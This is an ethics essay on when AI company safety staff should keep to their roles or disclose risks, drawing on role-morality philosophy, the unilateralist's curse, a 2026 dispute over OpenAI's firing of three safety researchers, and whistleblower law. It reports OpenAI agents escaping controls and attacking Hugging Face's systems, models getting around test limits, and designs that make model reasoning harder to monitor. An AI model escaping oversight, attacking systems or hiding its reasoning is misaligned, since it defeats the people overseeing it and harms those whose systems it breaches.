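The best reply to the objection is that the prospect of heavy personal loss can excuse someone from disclosing a wrong without excusing her for taking part in it. A man doesn't have to run into a burning house to save strangers, but he may not sell them smoke alarms he knows are faulty because he needs the commission. Most people accept that such a loss excuses failing to rescue others more readily than it excuses harming or deceiving them.

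An employee who refuses to sign a dishonest report may lose her job, and perhaps with it her health insurance or her right to stay in the country. If the consequences would be severe enough, she deserves very little blame for signing. But the report would still be dishonest, and she should do what she can without risking too much, such as putting her objection in writing and keeping a record of the result.

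The reply also supports a weaker conclusion than Davis wants. It explains why the evaluation lead must not contribute further to a misleading report, but Davis thinks she must also disclose, because the company can go on using the work she has already done. She can stop working on the report without telling anyone outside the company, but to correct the false impression that her earlier tests help to create, she may have to break her confidentiality agreement and risk a lawsuit. It seems reasonable to let her choose the way of correcting it that harms her least, as long as it has some chance of working. She could ask the company to take her tests out of the report or to say that it has left some results out. If it refuses, she could tell a regulator in confidence.

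An employee with a mortgage and no savings has a good excuse for not going to a journalist, but a much weaker one for signing. An employee who could live comfortably for years without the job can't use a colleague's mortgage as an excuse.

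## The case for keeping to the job

A large AI company may have hundreds of employees who could each decide, on their own judgement, what the public should know. People who think employees should keep to their roles accept that the public matters, but they think managers, boards, regulators and voters will usually look after it better than an employee acting alone.

### Dividing the moral work

A surgeon relies on the anaesthetist to watch the patient's breathing. Somebody at the hospital should ask whether the operation is a good use of money, but the anaesthetist should not do this while the patient is unconscious.

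*Ethics for Adversaries* (Applbaum, 2000) explains the idea of a division of moral labour, in which each person in an institution considers only some of the reasons that bear on a decision, while the institution as a whole considers all of them. Linda Keen could ignore the shortage of medical isotopes when she kept the Chalk River reactor shut, because it was Parliament's job to consider it.

In an AI company, evaluators find out what a model does, security staff protect it, and executives weigh its risks against everything else. An evaluator who tries to do all three jobs will probably do them badly. She may not know that engineers have already fixed the fault she found, or that only a few customers will get the model. Her colleagues also need to predict what she will do. If they expect her to publish their unfinished work whenever it worries her, they will stop showing it to her.

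Applbaum is sceptical of such arguments and thinks they often leave two gaps. Their defenders have to show how everyone's partial efforts add up to a good result. Those efforts may not add up at the evaluation lead's company, because the board hasn't heard about her test and the only person weighing it is the manager who wants to leave it out. Defenders also have to explain why it is right for someone to do an act just because an institution is right to allow it. A state may be right to keep cruel remarks legal, but people still shouldn't make them.

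### Nobody elected the employee

Suppose an evaluator leaks a result to stop a release. She may protect some people, but others may lose their jobs or wait longer for a useful product. None of them chose her to make that decision, and they can't vote her out if she makes it badly.

The economist Milton Friedman made a similar complaint about business executives. In *A Friedman doctrine* (Friedman, 1970), he argued that an executive is the agent of the company's owners and should run the company as they wish. That usually means making as much money as possible while obeying the law and "ethical custom". In Friedman's view, an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify is spending other people's money, because shareholders earn less, customers pay more or employees get lower wages.

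Friedman compares a company executive's spending on social causes to a tax. Elected legislatures impose taxes and courts settle disputes about them, but the executive decides by himself whom to tax and how to spend the proceeds. Friedman thinks that if the executive is going to act like a civil servant, the public should choose him through a political process. The executive may also be bad at it, since knowing how to run a company doesn't make someone an expert on inflation. Friedman says that people who think social problems are too urgent to wait for politics have failed to persuade their fellow citizens and want to get their way undemocratically.

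An evaluator who holds up a release also costs the owners money, and Friedman would ask who authorised her to spend it. But his article also limits how far her manager can use this argument. Friedman says that if people set up a corporation for a charitable purpose, such as running a hospital, its manager should pursue that purpose instead of profit. An AI company with a stated public mission may therefore have hired her to put safety ahead of revenue. Friedman also accepts that people may refuse to work for a company, or leave it, for reasons of conscience, because they then give up their own time and income. And he requires companies to compete "without deception or fraud", so a manager can't use Friedman's argument to defend misleading customers.

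The manager, like the evaluator, is unelected. The owners can give him authority over their money but not over risks to strangers, because they don't have that authority themselves. Legislatures and regulators have a much better claim to it. The argument from legitimacy is therefore a good reason for an evaluator not to block a release that a regulator approved after seeing all the evidence, but a poor reason to keep evidence from the regulator.

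### Secrets that protect the public

Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. The staff of the magazine *The Progressive* thought this secrecy let a small elite decide nuclear policy without public scrutiny. They pieced the mechanism together and published it, although they knew it might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to build the bomb. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, say it is perhaps too soon to tell whether publishing was a mistake. If it was, nobody could have undone it.

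An AI company can have secrets like this too. Suppose its tests show that a model will explain how to make a dangerous virus if someone words the request in a particular way. Publishing the wording would mostly help people who want the virus. Publishing details of the company's security might help someone steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model without the company's safeguards.

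An employee therefore has a reason to keep some secrets even when no confidentiality agreement binds her. She may also be a poor judge of what is safe to reveal, because details that look harmless separately can be dangerous together.

Even careful people misjudge such things. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, and this set off Britain's bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

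The argument applies much better to methods than to bad news. A bank can tell its customers about a burglary without publishing the safe's combination. Similarly, the evaluation lead could report that the model got around a limit in a small share of runs without explaining how.

A manager might also call a result dangerous just because it is embarrassing. After two studies appeared that some people thought could help develop biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for such material and ask outsiders for advice. An AI company could similarly let outside experts decide which details are too dangerous to publish, so that the decision doesn't rest with someone who is about to launch a product.

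### Lawyers and the adversary system

Lawyers have the most developed defence of keeping to a role. The philosopher David Luban calls the usual view of their job the standard conception. *Lawyers' Justice*, Edmundson's (1990) review of Luban's book, sets out the two principles of this view. The first is that a lawyer must be extremely zealous on the client's behalf, and the second is that she isn't responsible for the client's goals or for the means she uses to achieve them.

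Defenders of this conception appeal to the adversary system, in which each side's lawyer makes the best case she can and a judge or jury decides between them. A lawyer who held back because she thought her client was in the wrong would be deciding the case before the court heard it. In *A Modern Legal Ethics*, Daniel Markovits accepts that this division of work between lawyers and judges gives lawyers professional obligations to do things that would be plainly immoral in ordinary life, which he thinks include lying and cheating.

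In one of Luban's examples, a lawyer defending against a personal injury claim learned that the injured man had a life-threatening aneurysm. The man didn't know about it, and the lawyer didn't tell him.

Lawyers who justify their conduct by appealing to the court system are using what Luban calls the "adversary system excuse". He thinks it is a good excuse for criminal defence lawyers, because the state is so powerful that the accused needs extra protection. In civil cases between evenly matched parties, he thinks the adversary system is at best weakly justified and excuses only trivial departures from ordinary morality. Edmundson objects that civil courts also keep the peace, and that people need to feel somebody fought for them as hard as they would have fought for themselves.

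Even if Edmundson is right, an AI company is very different from a court. The injured man had a lawyer who could have sent him to a doctor, but nobody outside the evaluation lead's company can run her test, and readers of the report have no judge to hear the other side.

Applbaum thinks the most promising defence of adversaries' harsh tactics is fair play between people who willingly benefit from the same practice. Poker players can't complain about bluffing, because they all chose to play poker. This defence doesn't extend to a hospital reading a safety report, because the hospital hasn't agreed to a contest.

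### Luban's four-step test

Luban thinks that a role can sometimes excuse an act that would otherwise be wrong. Wasserman (1990), in *Should a Good Lawyer Do the Right Thing?*, quotes the four steps by which someone would have to show this:

1. The institution is morally good.
2. The structure of the institution justifies the role.
3. The obligation is essential to the role.
4. The obligation requires the act.

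Luban imagines a logistics officer for a charity that takes food to famine victims. She can get trucks only from a powerful local boss, and she overhears him sending someone to commit a murder. He tells her that if she warns the victim, she won't get the trucks. Luban thinks she could justify keeping silent, because the food will save many lives. An anthropologist doing research in the same village could not, even if she had to keep silent to finish her work, because knowing more about the village isn't worth a man's life.

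Wasserman says that such a justification is "only as strong as its weakest link". If the best defence of an institution is that it is no worse than the alternatives, that defence won't excuse much.

The evaluation lead's manager could apply the test to her company. He might say that its models help scientists develop medicines, and that it is better for careful people than careless people to build powerful AI. The company needs managers to approve what it publishes, and they can't do that unless employees generally accept their decisions. The argument is plausible so far, although the company can hardly claim to be careful while it hides evidence of risk.

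The last step is the weakest, because the company could go on developing medicines even with the result in the report. The logistics officer keeps silent so that people can eat, while the evaluation lead would do so to spare the company some bad publicity. But the excuse would succeed if the manager wanted to leave out only the exact steps the model took, because criminals could use them against hospitals that already had an older version. Leaving them out would then protect patients.

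Wasserman doubts that the test works even for lawyers, because a single act rarely affects how much good an institution does. In a real case, a man charged with one murder told his lawyers about two other victims, teenagers whom the authorities still listed as missing. The lawyers found and photographed the bodies but told nobody, while the families went on hoping. Luban defends the lawyers because a criminal defence depends on confidentiality. Wasserman answers that a defence depends on lawyers generally keeping secrets, and that these lawyers might have tipped off the authorities without doing the practice much harm.

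An employee could say the same about a single leak. Defenders of role morality would reply that anyone who breaks a rule can call it a single exception, and that a person who makes exceptions whenever she thinks best is no longer doing her job.

### The executioner of Paris

Applbaum (1995) examines this reply in *Professional Detachment* through the extreme case of Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris under Louis XVI. Sanson kept his post during the French Revolution, when he executed the king and then the members of one defeated faction after another.

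MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 26*, a set of teaching notes, summarises a debate Applbaum constructs between Sanson and a critic, the writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier. Sanson says that the court decides who will die and he only carries out the sentence. If he refused to execute people he thought innocent, he would be personally condemning everyone he did execute, and he would become a hired assassin. Any number of angry citizens would have killed Robespierre, he says, but only Sanson could execute him. He adds that he would resign if carrying out the state's orders no longer helped to keep order.

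Mercier answers that he isn't asking Sanson to kill anyone the court has spared, only to refuse sometimes when the court orders an execution. He adds that even if the law requires executions, it doesn't require anyone to be an executioner.

Sanson makes a point that applies to evaluators. If an evaluator leaked results whenever she disagreed with her company, people would start to treat her silence about any other report as approval of it.

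But Applbaum denies that people can change what they have done simply by renaming it in the terms of their role. A lawyer who tries to make a jury believe something false is still doing that even if he calls it zealous advocacy. Likewise, Sanson kills a man when he carries out a death sentence.

Luban (2008), in *The Inevitability of Conscience*, borrows Applbaum's example of a baseball player who hits a ball through a neighbour's window. Under the rules of baseball it is a home run, but he still has to pay for the window. Applbaum also invents acidball, which has the same rules plus one that cancels the player's debt to the neighbour, but a player who breaks a window still has to pay for it even if he says he was playing acidball.

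Similarly, if the evaluation lead took out the result, she would be following an editorial decision, and she would also be helping to give readers a false belief. She might still have a good enough reason, but it would have to be one she could give to the readers.

Norman Spaulding, one of the critics Luban answers, thinks ordinary morality is too vague and disputed to replace professional duties, and that lawyers should be "morally humble". Luban replies that morality is complicated because life is, and that people can still step back from their commitments and judge them. An employee who steps back and judges her commitments should remember that her colleagues may be doing the same.

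### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that five people at an AI company know about a dangerous technique, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. All five want what is best for the public. Each considers the question alone and has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that publishing would be good.

Each person therefore has a 90 per cent chance of keeping quiet. The chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance that at least one publishes. If 20 people know about the technique, that chance rises to 88 per cent. In general, if n people each have a probability p of mistakenly publishing, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

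Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. None of the 20 people is more reckless than the original five, but there are more chances for somebody to make a mistake, and one mistake is enough. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) compares it to an auction, where the winner is the bidder who valued the item most and so may have paid too much. The person who discloses a secret likewise tends to be the one who most overestimates the benefits.

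The formula assumes that people make their mistakes independently. Colleagues who read the same documents and talk every day will often make the same mistakes, and if the five always reached the same conclusion, the chance of disclosure would stay at 10 per cent. The formula also assumes that anyone who favours disclosure will go ahead, but many people would be afraid of losing their jobs. If only one in ten of those who wrongly favoured disclosure went ahead, the chance for 20 people would fall from 88 to about 18 per cent.

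The calculation also starts with a disclosure that is actually harmful. If the disclosure would do good, it helps that any of 20 people can make it, unless each waits for somebody else to go first.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. It tells people in this situation to become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards acting. They suggest several ways to do this:

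- People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, although this may be impossible if the information is itself dangerous.
- Each person can ask what she should believe if everyone else who could act has decided not to. In one version of the model, someone who is one of four such people should act only if her estimate of the benefit is above zero by at least the typical size of her errors.
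- People can keep their own opinions but let the group decide, by following existing laws and institutions, by voting, or by guessing how a vote would go.

American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar the next year, which produced guidelines for the research.

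The principle seems to give the wrong answer about Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought he shouldn't leak them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that an imaginary vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted to see the papers. This change matters for AI companies, because otherwise everyone with a vote might be on the company's payroll.

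They also concede that acting alone may have done more good than harm historically, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, argues against them using this concession. But they suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past often deferred too much to authority. By their own reasoning, the principle could make things worse at a company where employees are already afraid to speak.

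The same problem arises when any one person in a group can block an action. Suppose five managers must all approve a test result before the company publishes it, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly removing it. If they judge independently, an important result has a 41 per cent chance of being removed. So managers also have reason to distrust their own judgement when they can remove a result alone.

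The unilateralist's curse gives the evaluation lead no reason to avoid objecting internally. When she takes the result to the board, the directors can still disagree with her. If 20 employees raised mistaken objections, the directors would waste some time, but no secret would get out. She would also be sharing her evidence before anyone acts, as Bostrom and colleagues recommend. A confidential report to a regulator carries more risk because she can't control what happens next, but the regulator can still check her judgement before the public hears anything.

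### What the evaluation lead owes

Defenders of keeping to roles can agree that the evaluation lead should take the result to her manager's superiors, and to the board if necessary. If the directors consider the result and have an honest reason to leave it out, she should accept their decision, finish the report and not publish the result herself. The directors may know, for example, that engineers have fixed the fault, or they may have arranged to tell every customer privately.

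She has a duty to accept management's decision only if the right people made it. If executives tell her not to contact the board, she may contact it anyway, because she can't leave a decision to the directors if they don't know they have to make it.

She also doesn't have to help the company deceive people. If the directors know the result matters to customers and leave it out to make them believe the tests found nothing, they break even Friedman's rule. She may take her name off the report and refuse to work on it. The company can still publish it without her, so she isn't blocking a decision that belongs to others.

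If the law gives a regulator authority over the company's safety reports, she respects the division of labour by telling the regulator. Without such a regulator, the advice to leave public questions to public bodies is much weaker, because no public body is dealing with this one. Defenders of the view could then allow her to go to the press if the board had refused to act, the danger was serious, and she left out anything that would help someone misuse the model.

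Before doing that, she should find out why colleagues who saw the same result have kept quiet. If they are afraid of losing their jobs, their silence is only weak evidence that she is wrong. If they examined her test and found a fault in the software, she should probably keep quiet too.

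## Safety staff: who decides what the job requires

Employees can keep to their jobs only if they know what those jobs include. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, answered that "talking to METR was my job". METR is a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. OpenAI had let it investigate an attack by the company's own AI agents.

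Some people think the employer alone decides what a safety job includes. Others think an employer gives up some of this freedom when it tells the public what its safety staff do, just as a café that labels its cakes nut-free is no longer free to put nuts in them. They also think the law can limit the employer further. A pharmacy chain can decide whether its pharmacists also sell sunglasses, but if the law requires a pharmacist to check each prescription, a manager can't make the checks optional by rewriting the job description.

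### What companies tell the public about safety work

OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework gives the Safety Advisory Group a say before a release. A hospital choosing an AI model can't test the model's dangers itself, but it can read the framework and conclude that specialists have seen the test results. Published safety reports encourage readers to rely on the specialists even more, because they describe what the specialists found in a particular model.

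A company can reorganise these groups without announcing it. In April 2025, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* revealed that the head of OpenAI's Preparedness team had left the post weeks earlier. OpenAI had also moved his predecessor without a public announcement. A spokesperson said that the Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders served one-year terms, now handled all governance, and that several teams shared the preparedness work.

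An employer is entitled to reorganise like this, and no employee has a duty to preserve a particular team. But the company can't decently stop doing the work while telling people in its framework that the work continues. If a manager told an evaluator to stop sending results to the Safety Advisory Group, the evaluator could reply that the public believes the group sees them. The two might still disagree about which results matter, since no framework lists every test.

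The law now supports some of these frameworks. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It also forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about those risks. These duties apply to the company, but they limit the instructions a manager has the authority to give.

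OpenAI accepted another limit when it restructured as a public benefit corporation. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they allowed the restructuring. One requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. An evaluator isn't a director, but if her manager wants to drop a result because it would hurt sales, she can point out that even the directors couldn't use that reason.

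Officials have begun to ask whether OpenAI does what it says. In September 2026 the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) sent the company questions about its Safety and Security Committee. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), he alleges that the company assured the public its experimental tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has found the same problem in its models, and that it had published its own technical report and an independent one. No court has tested the allegations. But a company that assures the public of constant oversight is partly describing what certain employees do, so it can hardly say that their duties are purely its own business.

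### How the three researchers lost their jobs

In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Mikita Balesni led the work on a paper about chain of thought, the written reasoning that some models produce while working through a problem. Jasmine Wang was a co-author. They argued that this reasoning gives people a rare view of how AI agents make decisions, and that companies should preserve it.

By the summer of 2026, people at AI companies were discussing models that would reason for longer and write down less of their reasoning. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, describes what followed. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose members included the company's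 chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it with Greenblatt.

In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI allowed METR to conduct a limited inquiry, and METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the inquiry. Mia Glaese, the vice-president for research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outside groups, while Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. Korbak messaged Greenblatt through OpenAI's internal chat system and Signal, a private messaging app.

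METR published its report in late August. On 1 September a news site, The Information, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the story "confused". Within weeks the company told employees that it was investigating a leak. Its security staff asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later, around the start of October, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

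All three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies being the source of any such leak to The Information.

They also say OpenAI hardly explained its decision. In a post on X that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He says it gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning colleagues they were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

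Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed this access for her work, had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove it, and had opened one sensitive email by mistake, which she reported immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

OpenAI says the three broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and denies firing anyone for raising safety concerns. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ published as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, that they had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The company said Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It also referred to a "significant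 breach of trust" that the researchers had not mentioned, but said it generally keeps employment matters private.

The researchers posted an open letter on Thursday 8 October, and OpenAI answered it the next morning, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reported that they addressed the letter to board members and to bodies including the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and to let its researchers keep talking openly with outside experts. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines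 now are", as quoted in the newsletter thezvi. OpenAI's leaders said they strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

On 29 October twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, according to *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026). They also asked him to explain by 13 November what the three fired researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They cited a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

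The Democrats may soon be able to insist on answers. They won majorities in both houses of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so from January they will run the committees that can demand documents and testimony.

### Which facts would decide the dispute

An employee can exceed her role and still suffer retaliation. Suppose a company forbids staff to take test data home, but of all those who do, it punishes only the one who has criticised a release. She broke the rule, but the company punished her for the criticism. An employer can also fire an innocent person through an honest mistake. Evidence about what the three researchers did may therefore not show why OpenAI fired them.

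To know whether Korbak exceeded his role, we would need to know what he told METR and what his assignment allowed him to tell it. OpenAI made him a technical contact for an inquiry into its agents, so he must have had some authority to explain the logs. That authority wouldn't automatically cover the design of an unreleased model. He seems to have been doing his job if he wrote to Greenblatt about how the agents had coordinated their attack, but he would have needed permission to describe a secret architecture, even if he thought METR ought to know about it.

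Greenblatt was reading logs for METR's inquiry while also arguing publicly about how companies should design their models. Someone chatting with him could therefore easily have slipped from one subject to the other, and an investigator who saw only part of the chat could wrongly suspect that this had happened.

Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. They protect a conversation from anyone who later steals a phone, but someone who speaks for a company to an outside inquiry should normally leave a record so that his colleagues can check what he said on their behalf. But if OpenAI's managers knew that staff used Signal this way and never objected, the fair response was to tell them to stop. In their open letter, the researchers say they acted "within the working norms of the time", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute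 their dismissals in open letter*, and that they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Messages from those executives could confirm or refute this.

In Balesni's case, the important evidence is the wording of his authorisation and the version of the proposal he sent to Greenblatt. According to the letter, as reported by Scripps News, he took care to remove sensitive details. Even if he did, he could have missed something. OpenAI would then have to explain why it didn't forgive the mistake, since it says it is "extremely forgiving" of mistakes its staff make in good faith.

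Wang's case depends mostly on how she came to read the executive's email. If she opened one message by accident and reported it, she did what a careful employee should do. If she read the executive's messages repeatedly for her own purposes, she exceeded her role, whatever she thinks about safety. OpenAI has said the access wasn't the problem, which suggests that it is accusing her of something else it has not made public. Her dismissal may have little in common with Korbak's.

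Judging the company's motive requires evidence about how it treated other employees. The official explanation looks much weaker if colleagues who had never criticised OpenAI also used Signal to talk to METR and kept their jobs, and stronger if OpenAI had previously fired employees who hadn't criticised it for similar conduct. An independent investigator could examine the messages and the treatment of other staff, then publish a conclusion without revealing any secrets.

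According to thezvi, most outsiders who have commented believe the researchers, partly because of earlier disputes at OpenAI. In January 2026, for example, the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that it denied firing her because of her objections. Such disputes are a reason to investigate, but they are weak evidence about what three other people wrote in private messages.

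The House Democrats call the three "apparent whistleblowers". That description doesn't fit well with Korbak's defence that he was doing work the company had assigned him. If he is right, he doesn't need to show that the danger was serious enough to justify going outside the company, because OpenAI had assigned him to do so.

### The man who wrote the safety reports

David Robinson, whose job was much like the evaluation lead's, says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major product launches. He resigned after three and a half years and criticised the company's culture in an essay for The Atlantic. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) describes the essay, relying on TechCrunch's account. TechCrunch reported no connection between his resignation and the three dismissals.

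Robinson wrote that OpenAI releases systems, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. He said this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to plan as carefully as nuclear power plants or busy airports do, and said he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping planes or reactors safe. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was strengthening the security of its tests.

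Someone can therefore write accurate safety reports and still think the company is unsafe. If Robinson's job was to inform readers about each new model, it gave him a reason to resist misleading omissions but no authority over the company's hiring or the speed of its releases. He could only press others to change those.

He wrote that perhaps he should have stayed and done so, but that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had the chance to consider big changes. This is a problem for Collins's view that employees should use the purpose of their role to challenge what others demand of them. An employer can prevent such challenges without forbidding them, by leaving employees no time to make them. If the employer also tells the public that its safety staff act as a check on its decisions, it owes those staff enough time to do so.

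Robinson could also warn the public more easily than the evaluation lead can. He supported his argument with incidents that people already knew about, including the Hugging Face attack, while her warning depends on a result that nobody outside her company has seen.

### What staff may tell an evaluator in the next office

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less favourable terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's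 August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, the risks of models pursuing aims that people didn't intend (UA.News, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch). The exceptions include customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

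These rules answer several of the questions that OpenAI and its former researchers are arguing about. An Anthropic employee can tell from them that explaining a test to METR over lunch follows company policy and that describing a model's architecture breaks it.

But a clear rule can still leave out something that evaluators need. Suppose an Anthropic engineer learns that the company's next model will do most of its reasoning without writing it down. She isn't allowed to explain the design to METR, but it may be unclear whether she can say that the model will be harder to monitor. METR needs to know about this risk to assess it, but a cautious manager might say that disclosing it reveals too much about the architecture. METR's right to challenge redactions won't help, because it can't challenge the removal of information it doesn't know exists.

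The engineer should ask for permission to describe the effect without the design. If her manager refuses, she has a good reason to go above him, since the company invited METR in to assess this kind of risk. She doesn't have a similar reason to hand over the design, which could leak to a competitor or a foreign government.

OpenAI's arrangements are at an earlier stage. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI ran a pilot that embedded researchers from METR and Redwood to assess its safety systems, and that METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. On 9 October the company said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would make close collaboration with independent safety organisations "a core part" of its safety work. That is a public commitment about its employees' jobs as well as its contracts, because outsiders can't collaborate with staff who are afraid to answer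 them, as Korbak says his former colleagues now are.

To make the commitment meaningful, OpenAI would have to tell staff who may speak to assessors, about what, and through which channels, and name someone who can quickly answer questions about doubtful cases. METR has proposed that companies allow it to interview employees in private. Employees could then criticise their managers more easily, although the company would have to trust them not to reveal secrets. In return, the company would learn about problems that employees hide from their managers. In 2024, the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted a route to an independent organisation, and private interviews would provide part of one.

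An evaluator the company chooses is still a limited check on it. CNA also reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that experts worry about evaluators' independence. Even so, the Hugging Face inquiry made it easier for outsiders to question OpenAI. Casar, the congressman who later led the letter about the dismissals, complained that the company had not answered his earlier questions and pointed out that even METR didn't know whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

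### Laws that protect people because of their jobs

American law gives safety staff some protection against retaliation, but that protection depends on who they are, what they report and whom they tell. It may also depend on whether reporting is part of their job.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop a covered employee from reporting a danger, or punish her for reporting it, if she tells the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the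 act. Sayidali and colleagues note that the threshold for a catastrophic risk is high, at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The evaluation lead's job would probably make her a covered employee in California. One test in which a model got around its limits might not be enough to suggest a catastrophe on that scale. But if the missing result made the company's report materially misleading about a catastrophic risk, she could report a breach of the act.

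The technician who finds the same result in the network logs probably isn't a covered employee, so SB 53 wouldn't protect him if he spoke up. Yet if duties depend on knowledge, his duty to speak may be as strong as hers. California's general whistleblower statute would protect him if he reported a suspected violation of the law to a public authority or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate it. It wouldn't protect him if he warned about something dangerous but legal.

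METR is not on SB 53's list of recipients. It is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI, even when its staff work in OpenAI's building. So although Korbak probably counted as a covered employee, the act doesn't seem to protect what he told METR. It might protect the warnings he says he gave inside the company, if he gave them to the right people and reasonably believed the danger was catastrophic. Lawmakers could close this gap by adding to the list evaluators whom a company has formally invited in, at least for information the company has agreed to share.

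However, courts have sometimes refused to protect employees who reported problems, because reporting was their job. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), a Los Angeles prosecutor said his superiors had retaliated against him after he wrote a memo about misstatements in a police affidavit. The US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment didn't protect the memo, because he wrote it as part of his official duties. That ruling applies only to public employees, but in *McKenzie v. Renberg's* (1996), a federal appeals court applied a similar idea to a private company's personnel director, who had warned her employer about possible violations of overtime law. The court said she had merely done her job and had not made a complaint of her own.

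Employers have a reason to want this exception, because without it a compliance officer who writes warnings every week could present any dismissal as retaliation for the latest one. But she would still have to prove that the company fired her because of a warning, so the exception mostly hurts people with good cases. It would be perverse to apply it to safety staff. Korbak would prove that he had permission to talk to METR by showing that it was his job, and in a court that applied the exception, the same evidence could defeat his retaliation claim.

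California's general whistleblower statute protects reports even when making them is part of an employee's duties. An exception for such reports would make little sense in SB 53, which covers only people whose work is to deal with safety risks. A federal law for AI employees should say expressly whether these reports are protected, since courts have disagreed about how far the exception extends.

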